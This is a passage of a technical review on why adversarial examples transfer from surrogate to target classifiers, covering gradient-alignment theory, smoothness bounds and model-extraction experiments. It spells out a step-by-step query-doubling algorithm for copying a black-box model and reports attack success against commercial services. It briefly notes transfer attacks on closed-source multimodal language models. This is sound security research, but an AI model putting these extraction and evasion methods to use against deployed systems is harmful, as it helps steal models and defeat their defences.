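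This works only because the data happen to lie along a coordinate axis. If we rotate the whole example by 45 degrees, the target's weights become about (0.71, 0.71) and the surrogate's about (−70.0, 71.4). Their signs now match on only one of the two coordinates, so the effects of FGSM's two changes on the target's score cancel. Perfect agreement on the data therefore doesn't guarantee either kind of transfer.

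Swapping the original two models shows that alignment alone does not determine whether an attack transfers. With $x_1 + 100x_2$ as the target and $x_1$ as the surrogate, the alignment is still 0.01, but an attack of length 1, just enough to flip the surrogate, now flips the target too. The target's gradient is 100 times as long as the surrogate's, so even its small component along the attack direction is enough to flip the target. The alignment is low because it compares the transfer attack with the white-box attack on the same target, which needs a length of only 0.01.

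### Three factors and their measured effect

Demontis and colleagues accordingly separate three influences on transfer. The first is the size of the target's input gradients, $\|g\|$, which limits how much any small perturbation can achieve. Gradient alignment is the second. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, defined as its variance at an attack point when the surrogate is trained on different samples from the same source:

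$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat\theta,x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat\theta,x,y)\big]^2.$$

If this variance is large, the peaks that the attack finds in the surrogate's loss may result from the particular sample the surrogate was trained on, and the target may not have the same peaks.

The experiments used images of handwritten eights and nines. Each target learned from 5,900 images, and each surrogate learned from a separate 5,900 without querying the target. The models included support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complicated fits to the training data. For every pair of surrogate and target, the researchers averaged the gradient alignment over unmodified test images and compared it with two other measurements.

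One measure was the correlation between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target. Alignment correlated closely with it, but this is a weak test, because under the linear approximation a Euclidean perturbation is a rescaled gradient. The other measure, which comes much closer to testing the prediction, was the target's error rate under the transfer attack divided by its error rate under a white-box attack, both with perturbations of length 1. Alignment correlated with this ratio too, and both correlations were statistically significant in permutation tests. Experiments on Android malware, in which the attacker could add at most 30 features to each app, confirmed the main findings.

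The predictions about the other two factors also held on the digits. Among models of the same type, targets with larger input gradients made more errors under white-box attack, and surrogates with less variable losses produced attacks that transferred better.

The experiments support the claim that gradient alignment correlates with transfer regardless of the weights, although they did not measure weight distances. An attacker cannot use alignment directly to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

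### Bounds that allow for curvature

The linear approximation ignores how the gradient changes as the input moves. *TRS* (2021), by Yang and colleagues, limits this change by assuming that both models' losses are $\beta$-smooth, meaning that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the input gradient by at most $\beta d$. The true loss at distance $\epsilon$ then differs from the linear prediction by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, a bound that quadruples when the perturbation doubles, while the predicted rise in loss only doubles.

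With this assumption, Yang and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on targeted transfer with a Euclidean budget. They count an example as transferring if both models classify the original correctly and both give the perturbed input the chosen label. The lower bound on the probability of this is

$$(1-\alpha) - (\hat\eta+\eta) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+\hat c(1-\alpha)}{c+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}.$$

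Here $\alpha$ bounds the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, $\hat\eta$ and $\eta$ are the two models' ordinary error rates, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest alignment over all inputs and labels. The constants $\hat c$ and $c$ combine loss differences, gradient lengths and smoothness for the surrogate and the target, respectively. The bound rises with alignment, which Yang and colleagues point out is the only term that connects the two models.

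However, the bound is a very weak guarantee. If the surrogate is an exact copy of the target, $\hat c$ is the largest and $c$ the smallest value of almost the same expression, so $\hat c \geq c$. The bound is then zero or less as long as $c + \epsilon$ is positive, which the paper's interpretation requires. Because it guarantees nothing in the one case where transfer is certain, the bound shows the direction of alignment's effect better than its size.

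The upper bound is more useful when the budget is small. It also assumes that no input gradient is longer than $B$, and it limits the probability of transfer to

$$\frac{\hat\xi + \xi}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here $\hat\xi$ and $\xi$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the chosen label on an unmodified input, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest alignment anywhere.

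Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $\epsilon B = 1.9$ and $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.1$. If the gradients are perpendicular everywhere, at most about 30% of inputs can yield a transferable example. If they are perfectly aligned somewhere, the formula gives an upper bound of 200%, which rules out nothing. The bound also rules out nothing for perpendicular gradients if $\beta\epsilon^2$ rises to 0.7.

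Smoothness matters because perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two decision boundaries can be staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. Their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, but the boundaries are never more than a step apart. A perturbation that goes more than a step past the diagonal therefore fools both models.

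Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles, groups of models that classify jointly, to have perpendicular gradients. They tested these on the full set of MNIST handwritten digits, using a white-box PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. An ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.0% when the training also encouraged smoothness around each image. Some of that gain may come from each model being harder to attack by itself, rather than from less transfer between them.

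Neither bound has a term for weights. The bounds don't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because the gradients of these networks jump where their linear pieces meet, and no finite $\beta$ can bound a jump. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) splits the upper bound for untargeted attacks into separate smoothness and gradient limits for each model, but the bound still depends on the models' behaviour in the same way.

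Other theories replace gradient alignment with different measures of behavioural closeness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the largest gap between the surrogate's and target's losses in a small region around the adversarial example. This measure would detect the difference between $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ that cannot be seen from the data.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) studies attacks on models that control robots, and compares internal features instead. It assumes that the target's features are approximately a linear transformation of the surrogate's, $f(x) = \hat f(x)A + e(x)$, where the leftover term $e$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_E$ under the attack. If the attack moves the surrogate's features by a distance $d$, the target's features must move by at least $\sigma_{\min}d - \varepsilon_E$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction.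 With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon_E = 1$, the target's features move by at least 4. The matrix $A$ can reorder, rescale or mix features, so this assumption is much looser than requiring the weights to match.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An attack can succeed without closely following the gradient. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves that at most $1/a^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $a$ with the same gradient, and that this many exist if the input has enough dimensions. The limit is 4 directions at $a = 0.5$ and 100 at $a = 0.1$. A model that fails even under perturbations weakly aligned with its gradient therefore has many separate directions of attack, and a second model may share some of them.

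Tramèr and colleagues looked for shared directions in two fully connected networks of different depths, trained on MNIST. With perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the source in 80% of cases and the target in 63%.

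They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Starting at a test input, they moved along a line until each of two models changed its label, then recorded the difference between the two distances. The line led towards an adversarial example, the nearest test input of another class or a random point. For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. The main exception was adversarial directions computed on a support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger.

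In one comparison between two neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32. Training the target on adversarial examples to make it more robust increased the gap to 0.63. The two distances then add up to 2.27, well within the budget of 5, so an attack that uses the full budget usually overshoots both boundaries. These models were unlike the pair $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$, whose boundaries agree on the data but diverge away from it.

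Part of the similarity comes directly from the data. For the task of separating threes from sevens, Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that uses no surrogate. They computed the difference between the average three and the average seven, and shifted each image by a length of 4 along that difference, towards the other class.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
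| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Their theorem gives conditions under which such a shift must fool a model some of the time. The weights of the model's last layer must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in its internal features, and the features must preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network failed the second condition and was also the least affected. The first condition constrains the weights only in relation to the data, so two models can each satisfy it without having similar weights.

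Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails. They started with linear and quadratic models that distinguished threes from sevens with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them at rates above 60%. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every three and equal signs in every seven. The product of these pixels, which a quadratic model can compute but a linear one cannot, identifies the digit perfectly. Both models remained easy to attack, but attacks on the linear model used ordinary pixel changes, while attacks on the quadratic model targeted the signs of the two central pixels, and neither attack transferred.

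Two accurate, vulnerable models therefore need not share adversarial examples. Model extraction might still let an attack transfer. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who steals a sufficiently close approximation of any model vulnerable to white-box attacks can attack the original. They require the copy to be close to the target model, but not to have its weights.

### Features that belong to the data

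In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the similar gradients and boundaries of independently trained models to patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. With labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is clearly positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary perturbs every input within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards both kinds. Models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all.

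To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled throughout. They trained fresh classifiers on it and tested them on the original, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random. Accuracy was 43.7% when every class had a fixed replacement, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%.

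Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-replacement data to test transfer. They trained five architectures on data perturbed against a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The better an architecture learned from these data, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary classifier of that architecture. The trend fits the explanation, but it rests on only five architectures. The relabelled data also resemble the data collected in model extraction, because each new label is the answer the attack made the original classifier give. The new classifiers may therefore have learned partly from its behaviour.

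But they did not need its weights. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain only the features that an existing model used. To check that the images did not just encode this model's weights, they trained networks of other architectures on the images and got the same results. If shared features cause transfer, a surrogate needs to use the same brittle patterns in a similar way, and can do so with different weights.

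The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and cannot be used to train a new model to classify well. Robust and non-robust features are also not necessarily separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds a relationship between them and uses it to make targeted examples that transfer well.

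### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The derivation of $R$ uses the gradients at the original input, but PGD computes a new gradient after every step. If the gradients turn quickly, alignment at the original input predicts little about alignment at later steps. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared a model's gradient at an image with its gradients after random changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. For a standard ResNet-50, the average cosine was about 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. The paper's attacks on the same kind of images allowed changes of up to 16/255.

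The same study examined ten-step attacks on eight pairs of surrogate and target, testing whether alignment predicted the images for which randomly resizing the input at each step would change the attack's outcome. The shift in alignment at the original image predicted this for none of the pairs. Alignment averaged over all ten steps was a significant predictor for all eight, but the median correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. This is indirect evidence that alignment matters along the whole path, because the test measured the effect of resizing rather than transfer itself.

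Repeated steps can also move an attack away from what the models share. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on language models that accept images, splits the surrogate's gradient into a part common to several models and a part specific to the surrogate. Sign-based updates accumulate the specific part over the iterations. The surrogate with weights (1, −0.01) shows how harmful this can be, because the sign function makes the step in its tiny, wrong component as large as the step in its large, correct one.

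Errors in the linear approximation can also favour the transfer attack. Under the formula, a transfer attack can never do better than the white-box attack, since $R$ is at most 1. Yet Demontis and colleagues found ratios above 1 for poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data instead of its inputs, and they cite earlier work reporting the same for adversarial examples. A white-box attack can get stuck at a local maximum of the target's loss, while an attack on a smoother surrogate may pass over it.

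The approximation is less reliable for targeted attacks, because lowering the loss for the chosen label may not be enough to make the model predict it. Suppose the target model's logits are 4 for the correct class, 3 for a second class and 0 for the attacker's chosen class. A transferred perturbation that lowers the first by 2 and raises the last by 1 gives 2, 3 and 1. The model now predicts the second class, so an untargeted attack has succeeded, but the chosen class still has the lowest logit. Making the model predict the chosen class takes a larger perturbation, over which the gradients can diverge more. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made with the methods available in 2016 almost never transferred with their chosen labels, although untargeted ones transferred easily.

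Guarantees for targeted transfer still hold only locally. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that its method of matching image features brings the target model closer to the attacker's goal than a simpler method does. The proof covers one sufficiently small gradient step and assumes that the target model's gradient changes at a limited rate. It does not show that the attack reaches the goal.

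## Experiments with surrogates trained on the target's answers

Training a surrogate on the target's answers teaches it to give the same answers, but nothing in the training pushes its weights towards the target's. Jagielski and colleagues expected more adversarial examples to transfer from surrogates that agreed more with the target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses agreement on test samples to measure how precisely the attacker has replicated the target's decision boundaries, and lists parameter similarity separately. Experiments that measured both agreement and transfer on the same surrogates found a much weaker connection between the two than expected.

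### Training the surrogate in rounds

Papernot and colleagues wanted to train a surrogate without a large set of real inputs. Random inputs did not work. Surrogates trained on the target's answers to Gaussian noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target classifies. The algorithm therefore starts with a few real inputs and adds synthetic ones in rounds. For handwritten digits it works as follows:

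1. The attacker collects a starting set $S_0$, such as ten images of each digit, and picks an architecture that suits the task.
2. The attacker sends each new image $x$ to the target and records its label $c(x)$.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
4. For each image, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's score for $c(x)$ with respect to the pixels. Moving every pixel by a step $\lambda$ according to the gradient's sign gives a new image:

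$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \hat f(x)_{c(x)}\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\}.$$

5. The attacker returns to step 2 with the enlarged set.

The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Each new image is an existing one shifted in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, and the target's answers on these images help bring the surrogate's decision boundary closer to the target's.

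Ten rounds of doubling take 102,400 queries. If the attacker instead extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, ten rounds take 3,600. Reversing the direction of the step every few rounds can raise the surrogate's agreement with the target, possibly because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range. When both models were neural networks, the reversals raised agreement after nine rounds from 78.0% to 89.3%. With both the reversals and the reduced number of queries, agreement was 82.9%.

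### Poor copies that still attack well

Papernot and colleagues first tried the attack on MetaMind, a company whose online service trained and hosted classifiers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a network on them that reached 94.97% accuracy. The researchers didn't know the network's architecture and could see only the labels it returned. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad, and reached 67.00%. They then used FGSM to make adversarial examples from both surrogates, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target misclassified 84.24% of the examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second.

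The second surrogate was a poor copy of the target. It classified 67% of test images correctly and the target misclassified 5%, so the two could have agreed on at most about 72%. The transfer rate was higher than that, which is possible because an untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label.

A similar experiment used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Two surrogates reached 71.42% accuracy and a third reached 60.12%. Between 64.24% and 69.03% of their adversarial examples transferred at the same perturbation limit. Examples from the least accurate surrogate transferred at least as often as those from the other two, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

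Papernot and colleagues' own comparison of architectures complicates this conclusion. They trained nine surrogates for one MNIST target and attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.4. The surrogate with the target's architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%. Five others with convolutional layers reached 61% to 66%, and three without them reached 43% to 54%. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited, and larger perturbations did narrow the gap. But accuracy and transfer rate correlate at 0.88 across the nine surrogates. Nearly all of that correlation comes from architecture, since the matching surrogate is best on both measures and the three without convolutional layers are worst on both. Among the remaining five, the more accurate surrogates do not have higher transfer rates.

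### Targets with no weights to match

The method needs a gradient only from the surrogate, so an attacker can use it on a target that has no useful gradient or one whose defence hides it. Papernot and colleagues copied two targets without useful gradients, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares an input with stored training images and has no trained weights. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values, so its output stays constant until a pixel crosses a threshold.

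A neural surrogate agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 85.67% of test images and with the decision tree on 61.10%. A logistic regression surrogate, which has no hidden layers, agreed with them on 71.02% and 34.14%, respectively. Papernot and colleagues give no transfer rates for these targets, so the results show that a surrogate can copy the labels of a different kind of model, but not that attacks transfer.

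The evidence on transfer comes from classifiers that Amazon's and Google's commercial services trained on uploaded data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST images, got models with about 92% accuracy, and attacked them with image changes of up to 0.3.

| Surrogate | Queries | Transfer to Amazon | Transfer to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
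| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression. The 96.19% is less surprising given that the surrogate and target were the same kind of model, and similar weights may be part of the reason the attack worked so well.

Similar weights cannot explain why adversarial examples from the neural networks transferred to the same model. A logistic regression for these images has 7,850 parameters, with 784 weights and one bias for each of the ten digits. The neural surrogates had over 100,000 parameters spread over several layers, so the distance between their weights and the target's cannot be measured. After 6,400 queries, the neural network's examples still transferred slightly more often than those from the logistic regression surrogate. Google did not disclose what kind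 of model it used, so the 88.94% transfer rate against it may or may not be another case of transfer between different kinds of model.

FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient, so Papernot and colleagues checked how often the signs for the nine surrogates in the architecture experiment matched the target's. For every surrogate, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its signs were independent of the target's. For the surrogate they followed through training, matches were most common on the central pixels, where the digits are, and became more common over the rounds. Surrogates with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels on which the signs frequently matched.

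This supports gradient similarity as the explanation, but mostly by visual comparison. The test statistic does not rank the surrogates by how well their adversarial examples transferred, since it is lowest for the surrogate with the target's architecture, whose examples transferred best.

### Choosing queries for agreement or for transfer

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of choosing queries and recorded agreement and transfer. Their targets classified MNIST digits and German traffic signs. The surrogates had the target's architecture but random starting weights, and their training began with ten real images per class. They averaged agreement over classes, so rare traffic signs count as much as common ones. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 64/255.

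Three query strategies matter most for the comparison:

- Single-step queries follow the doubling algorithm of Papernot and colleagues. Juuti and colleagues take the step that raises the surrogate's loss, which moves images towards its decision boundary. The formula that Papernot and colleagues printed steps the opposite way.
- Random-class queries move each image in several small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class.
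- Colour-shift queries change the brightness or colour balance of the whole image and use no gradient.

On MNIST, a surrogate trained with about 100,000 single-step queries reached 95.1% agreement with the target, 56.2% untargeted transfer and 10.6% targeted transfer. With random-class queries, the figures were 97.9%, 87.7% and 39.3%. Targeted transfer nearly quadrupled, although agreement rose by less than three percentage points. Noise does not explain these rates, since random changes within the same limit fooled the target only 7.5% of the time in a related test.

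On traffic signs, the order reversed. Colour-shift queries produced the highest agreement, 62.5%, but only 27.5% targeted transfer. Random-class queries produced 47.6% agreement and 84.8% targeted transfer. Even single-step queries, which produced only 16.9% agreement, achieved 41.1% targeted transfer, more than colour shifts did. Untargeted transfer hardly depended on agreement. In a comparison of five strategies, it was at least 98% for all of them, while agreement ranged from 26% to 64%.

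A likely reason is that random-class queries are themselves targeted adversarial examples, crafted on an earlier version of the surrogate. By training on the target's answers to them, the surrogate learns to match those answers on the kind of input the final attack uses. Colour shifts teach the surrogate about lighting, which helps with photographs of varying contrast, but they provide little information about which small changes lead to another class.

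Agreement on random inputs did not predict transfer any better. An earlier extraction method that sends only synthetic queries, starting from random points, had the highest agreement on uniformly random MNIST inputs, but its agreement on real digits was 6.3% and its targeted transfer rate was 1.1%.

The form of the target's answers also affected transfer. Juuti and colleagues trained some surrogates on the target's labels and others on its full list of class probabilities. Using probabilities raised agreement with the target by at most three points, but with 50 real images per class and no synthetic queries, it raised untargeted transfer on MNIST from 48% to 65% and targeted transfer on traffic signs from 25% to 35%. Probabilities show how fast the target's confidence changes from one input to another, so a surrogate can learn more from them about the slope of the target's output. *Explore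 the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also found that its own attack and earlier ones improved when the surrogate could learn from probabilities.

Juuti and colleagues then tested every pairing of target and surrogate among five MNIST architectures with one to five layers. A surrogate more complex than the target usually agreed with it at least as often as a surrogate with the same architecture did. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred less often in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs than in the matched ones, though the drop was less than 1% in two of them. For the three-layer target, the transfer rate was 78.4% with a three-layer surrogate and roughly half that with a four-layer one.

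Architecture seems to matter more here than in the experiments of Papernot and colleagues, perhaps partly because the perturbations were smaller. But a shared architecture did not guarantee success. Transfer rates among the five matched pairs ranged from 99.4% for the one-layer networks to 15.5% for the five-layer ones. Better queries can partly compensate for a difference in architecture. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports a 68% improvement in attack success over earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a VGG-16 surrogate against a ResNet-34.

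### The same answers, trained on twice

Two surrogates trained on identical answers can still differ, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They collected the target's answers once and trained ten surrogates on them in each of four conditions. They measured how often the surrogates in each condition agreed with one another on test images, on FGSM examples crafted on the target with changes of up to 25/255, and on uniformly random inputs.

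| What the training runs shared | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Surrogates that shared neither agreed with each other on 93.4% of test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples, so training on the target's answers did not determine how a surrogate classified the adversarial examples. When two surrogates disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with the target, so a 32.9% disagreement rate means that the average surrogate differs from the target on at least 16% of these examples.

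The 67.1% measures how often surrogates agree on examples that came from the target, so it is not a transfer rate. Two surrogates count as disagreeing when an example fools both but they give different wrong labels, so untargeted transfer between these models could be considerably higher.

This experiment also comes close to testing whether similar weights help. Two runs that share their starting weights and data order differ only because of small numerical differences in the graphics hardware, so their final weights are probably closer than those of unrelated runs. Sharing both raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points on adversarial examples and 0.3 on test images. That fits the idea that closer weights help, but Jagielski and colleagues did not measure weight distances, and the surrogates' behaviour also became more similar. Sharing just one of the two brought no gain. Even with both shared,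 the surrogates disagreed on more than a quarter of the adversarial examples.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found a similar spread around individual surrogates. Its experiments randomly switched off between 1% and 10% of a surrogate's neurons and sampled 500 variants at each setting. On a set of chest X-rays, agreement with the target was strong, but the variants gave conflicting predictions for many inputs. The study leaves adversarial transfer as an open question.

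### Spiking targets and noisy answers

A target that answers at random makes agreement harder to interpret. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied such a target. In a spiking neural network, neurons send pulses over a series of time steps instead of passing on a single number. Each spiking neuron has a potential

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + I_t - V_{\mathrm{th}} S_{t-1},$$

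where $I_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $\beta = 0.95$ makes the stored potential leak away slowly. The neuron fires ($S_t = 1$) when $V_t$ exceeds the threshold $V_{\mathrm{th}} = 1$, and the last term then lowers its potential.

The randomness comes from the input. At each of ten time steps, a pixel fires with a probability equal to its brightness. A pixel with brightness 0.7 fires about seven times, but the exact pattern changes with every query, so the same image can receive different labels.

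Moshruba and Parsa trained a spiking and an ordinary target with the same layer sizes on each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They attacked every target with four query strategies, which gives 12 comparisons. Each attack had 102,400 queries, received only labels and trained an ordinary network as the surrogate. The surrogate had the same architecture as the ordinary target but differed from the spiking target in its input encoding and its neurons.

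On natural test images, the surrogates matched both kinds of target about equally well. Agreement was clearly lower for the spiking target in only two of the 12 comparisons. The other measures differed more. Averaged over all 12, agreement on random inputs was 38% lower for spiking targets (0.316 versus 0.507), and targeted transfer was 54% lower (0.077 versus 0.170). The difference in targeted transfer varied a lot, with clearly lower transfer in five comparisons and about the same in six. Untargeted transfer was lower in nine comparisons, and its average over all 12 was lower by 0.097.

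These results could mean that a spiking network's decision boundaries are harder to copy, or just that its answers are noisy. Suppose the target labels an image "3" in 60% of queries and "5" in 40%. The best possible surrogate always answers "3", but it matches the target's answer to a single query only 60% of the time. On random inputs, the spiking MNIST target gave its most frequent label in 63.6% of queries, which limits any surrogate to about 63.6% agreement. When Moshruba and Parsa divided agreement by each dataset's ceiling, the average shortfall on random inputs fell from 38% to 8%.

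Noise can put wrong labels in the training data, which can distort the surrogate's decision boundaries and reduce transfer. It also inflates the measured transfer rate, because a label that changes by chance counts as a successful untargeted attack.

An attacker can remove much of the noise by querying each image five times and keeping the most common answer. Moshruba and Parsa tested this with single-step queries on MNIST. They kept the total number of queries the same, so the attacker could label only a fifth as many images.

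| Target and attacker | Agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, one query per image | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, majority of five | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary, one query per image | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |

Majority voting did not change the spiking surrogate's agreement with its target, the usual measure of a good copy, but it raised targeted transfer sixfold, to the level of the ordinary target. On natural digits the target's answers were already 99.7% consistent, so noise there cannot account for the remaining gap in agreement. The target's answers were less stable on the synthetic queries, which moved away from the natural images.

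The result comes from three runs of one attack on one dataset, and a targeted transfer rate of 12% is still low. But in this setting, using a different kind of neuron did not make the spiking target harder to fool.

### High agreement with weak transfer

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a sharper contrast between architectures. Their target was a ResNet-34 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92.18% accuracy. They took five surrogates with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them together on the target's labels for 30,000 ImageNet images. In each round, they chose new images on which the surrogates were uncertain or disagreed.

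EfficientNet-B2 reached the highest agreement with the target, 87.12%, but only 54.81% of its adversarial examples transferred. The ResNet surrogate, which had the same architecture as the target, reached 75.33% agreement, and 97.64% of its examples transferred. AlexNet had by far the lowest agreement, 64.31%, yet its examples transferred more often than EfficientNet-B2's. The attack was PGD with changes of up to 8/255. Each agreement figure is the highest that the surrogate reached at any point, so it may not describe the version used to craft the examples.

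Jindal and colleagues say the transfer was weak because EfficientNet and MobileNet learned decision boundaries that differ from the target's. That is plausible, but their only evidence for this difference is the weak transfer itself.

Architecture cannot fully explain the differences in transfer either. For an earlier extraction method with a ResNet surrogate, Jindal and colleagues report almost the same agreement, 75.26%, but a transfer rate of only 63.56%. They took that transfer rate from another paper, whose target may have differed from theirs. If the comparison is fair, two surrogates with the same architecture and nearly the same agreement differed in transfer by 34 percentage points.

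### Which kind of closeness tracks transfer

The table lists experiments that report both agreement on natural test images and transfer. Juuti and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64/255, as did Moshruba and Parsa, while Jindal and colleagues allowed 8/255. Juuti and colleagues measured transfer on the attacker's starting images instead of test images. Because of these differences, the rates are comparable only within a study. A dash marks a setting with no reported figure.

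| Study and data | Surrogate | Queries | Agreement | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juuti and colleagues, MNIST | Target's architecture | 102,400, single-step | 95.1% | 56.2% | 10.6% |
| Same study, MNIST | Target's architecture | 102,400, random-class | 97.9% | 87.7% | 39.3% |
| Same study, traffic signs | Target's architecture | 110,880, single-step | 16.9% | – | 41.1% |
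| Same study, traffic signs | Target's architecture | 110,880, random-class | 47.6% | – | 84.8% |
| Same study, traffic signs | Target's architecture | 110,880, colour-shift | 62.5% | – | 27.5% |
| Jindal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, as the target | 30,000 photographs | 75.3% | 97.6% | – |
| Same study, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 30,000 photographs | 81.3% | 71.6% | – |
| Same study, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 30,000 photographs | 64.3% | 59.7% | – |
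| Same study, CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B2 | 30,000 photographs | 87.1% | 54.8% | – |
| Same study, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3 | 30,000 photographs | 80.6% | 52.4% | – |
| Moshruba and Parsa, MNIST, ordinary target | Target's architecture | 102,400, random-class | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Same study, MNIST, spiking target | Ordinary network | 102,400, random-class | 91.3% | 69.4% | 15.4% |
| Same study, Fashion-MNIST, ordinary target | Target's architecture | 102,400, single-step | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
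| Same study, Fashion-MNIST, ordinary target | Target's architecture | 102,400, random-class | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| Same study, CIFAR-10, ordinary target | Target's architecture | 102,400, random-class | 24.9% | 50.5% | 4.7% |

Agreement on natural images poorly predicts untargeted transfer. Across Moshruba and Parsa's 12 attacks on ordinary targets, the correlation between the two is 0.17. The correlation with targeted transfer is 0.53, but much of that comes from CIFAR-10, where the surrogates barely learned the task and both agreement and targeted transfer were low. Very low agreement may limit targeted attacks, as it did there, but the traffic-sign results show that it does not always limit them.

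Of the measures of closeness, agreement on perturbed inputs tracks transfer best, but it measures nearly the same thing as the transfer rate, so it can't explain it. Similar input gradients explain more. They account for why training on probabilities improved transfer with little change in agreement, and they fit the matching gradient signs that Papernot and colleagues observed. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments in the table measured gradient alignment.

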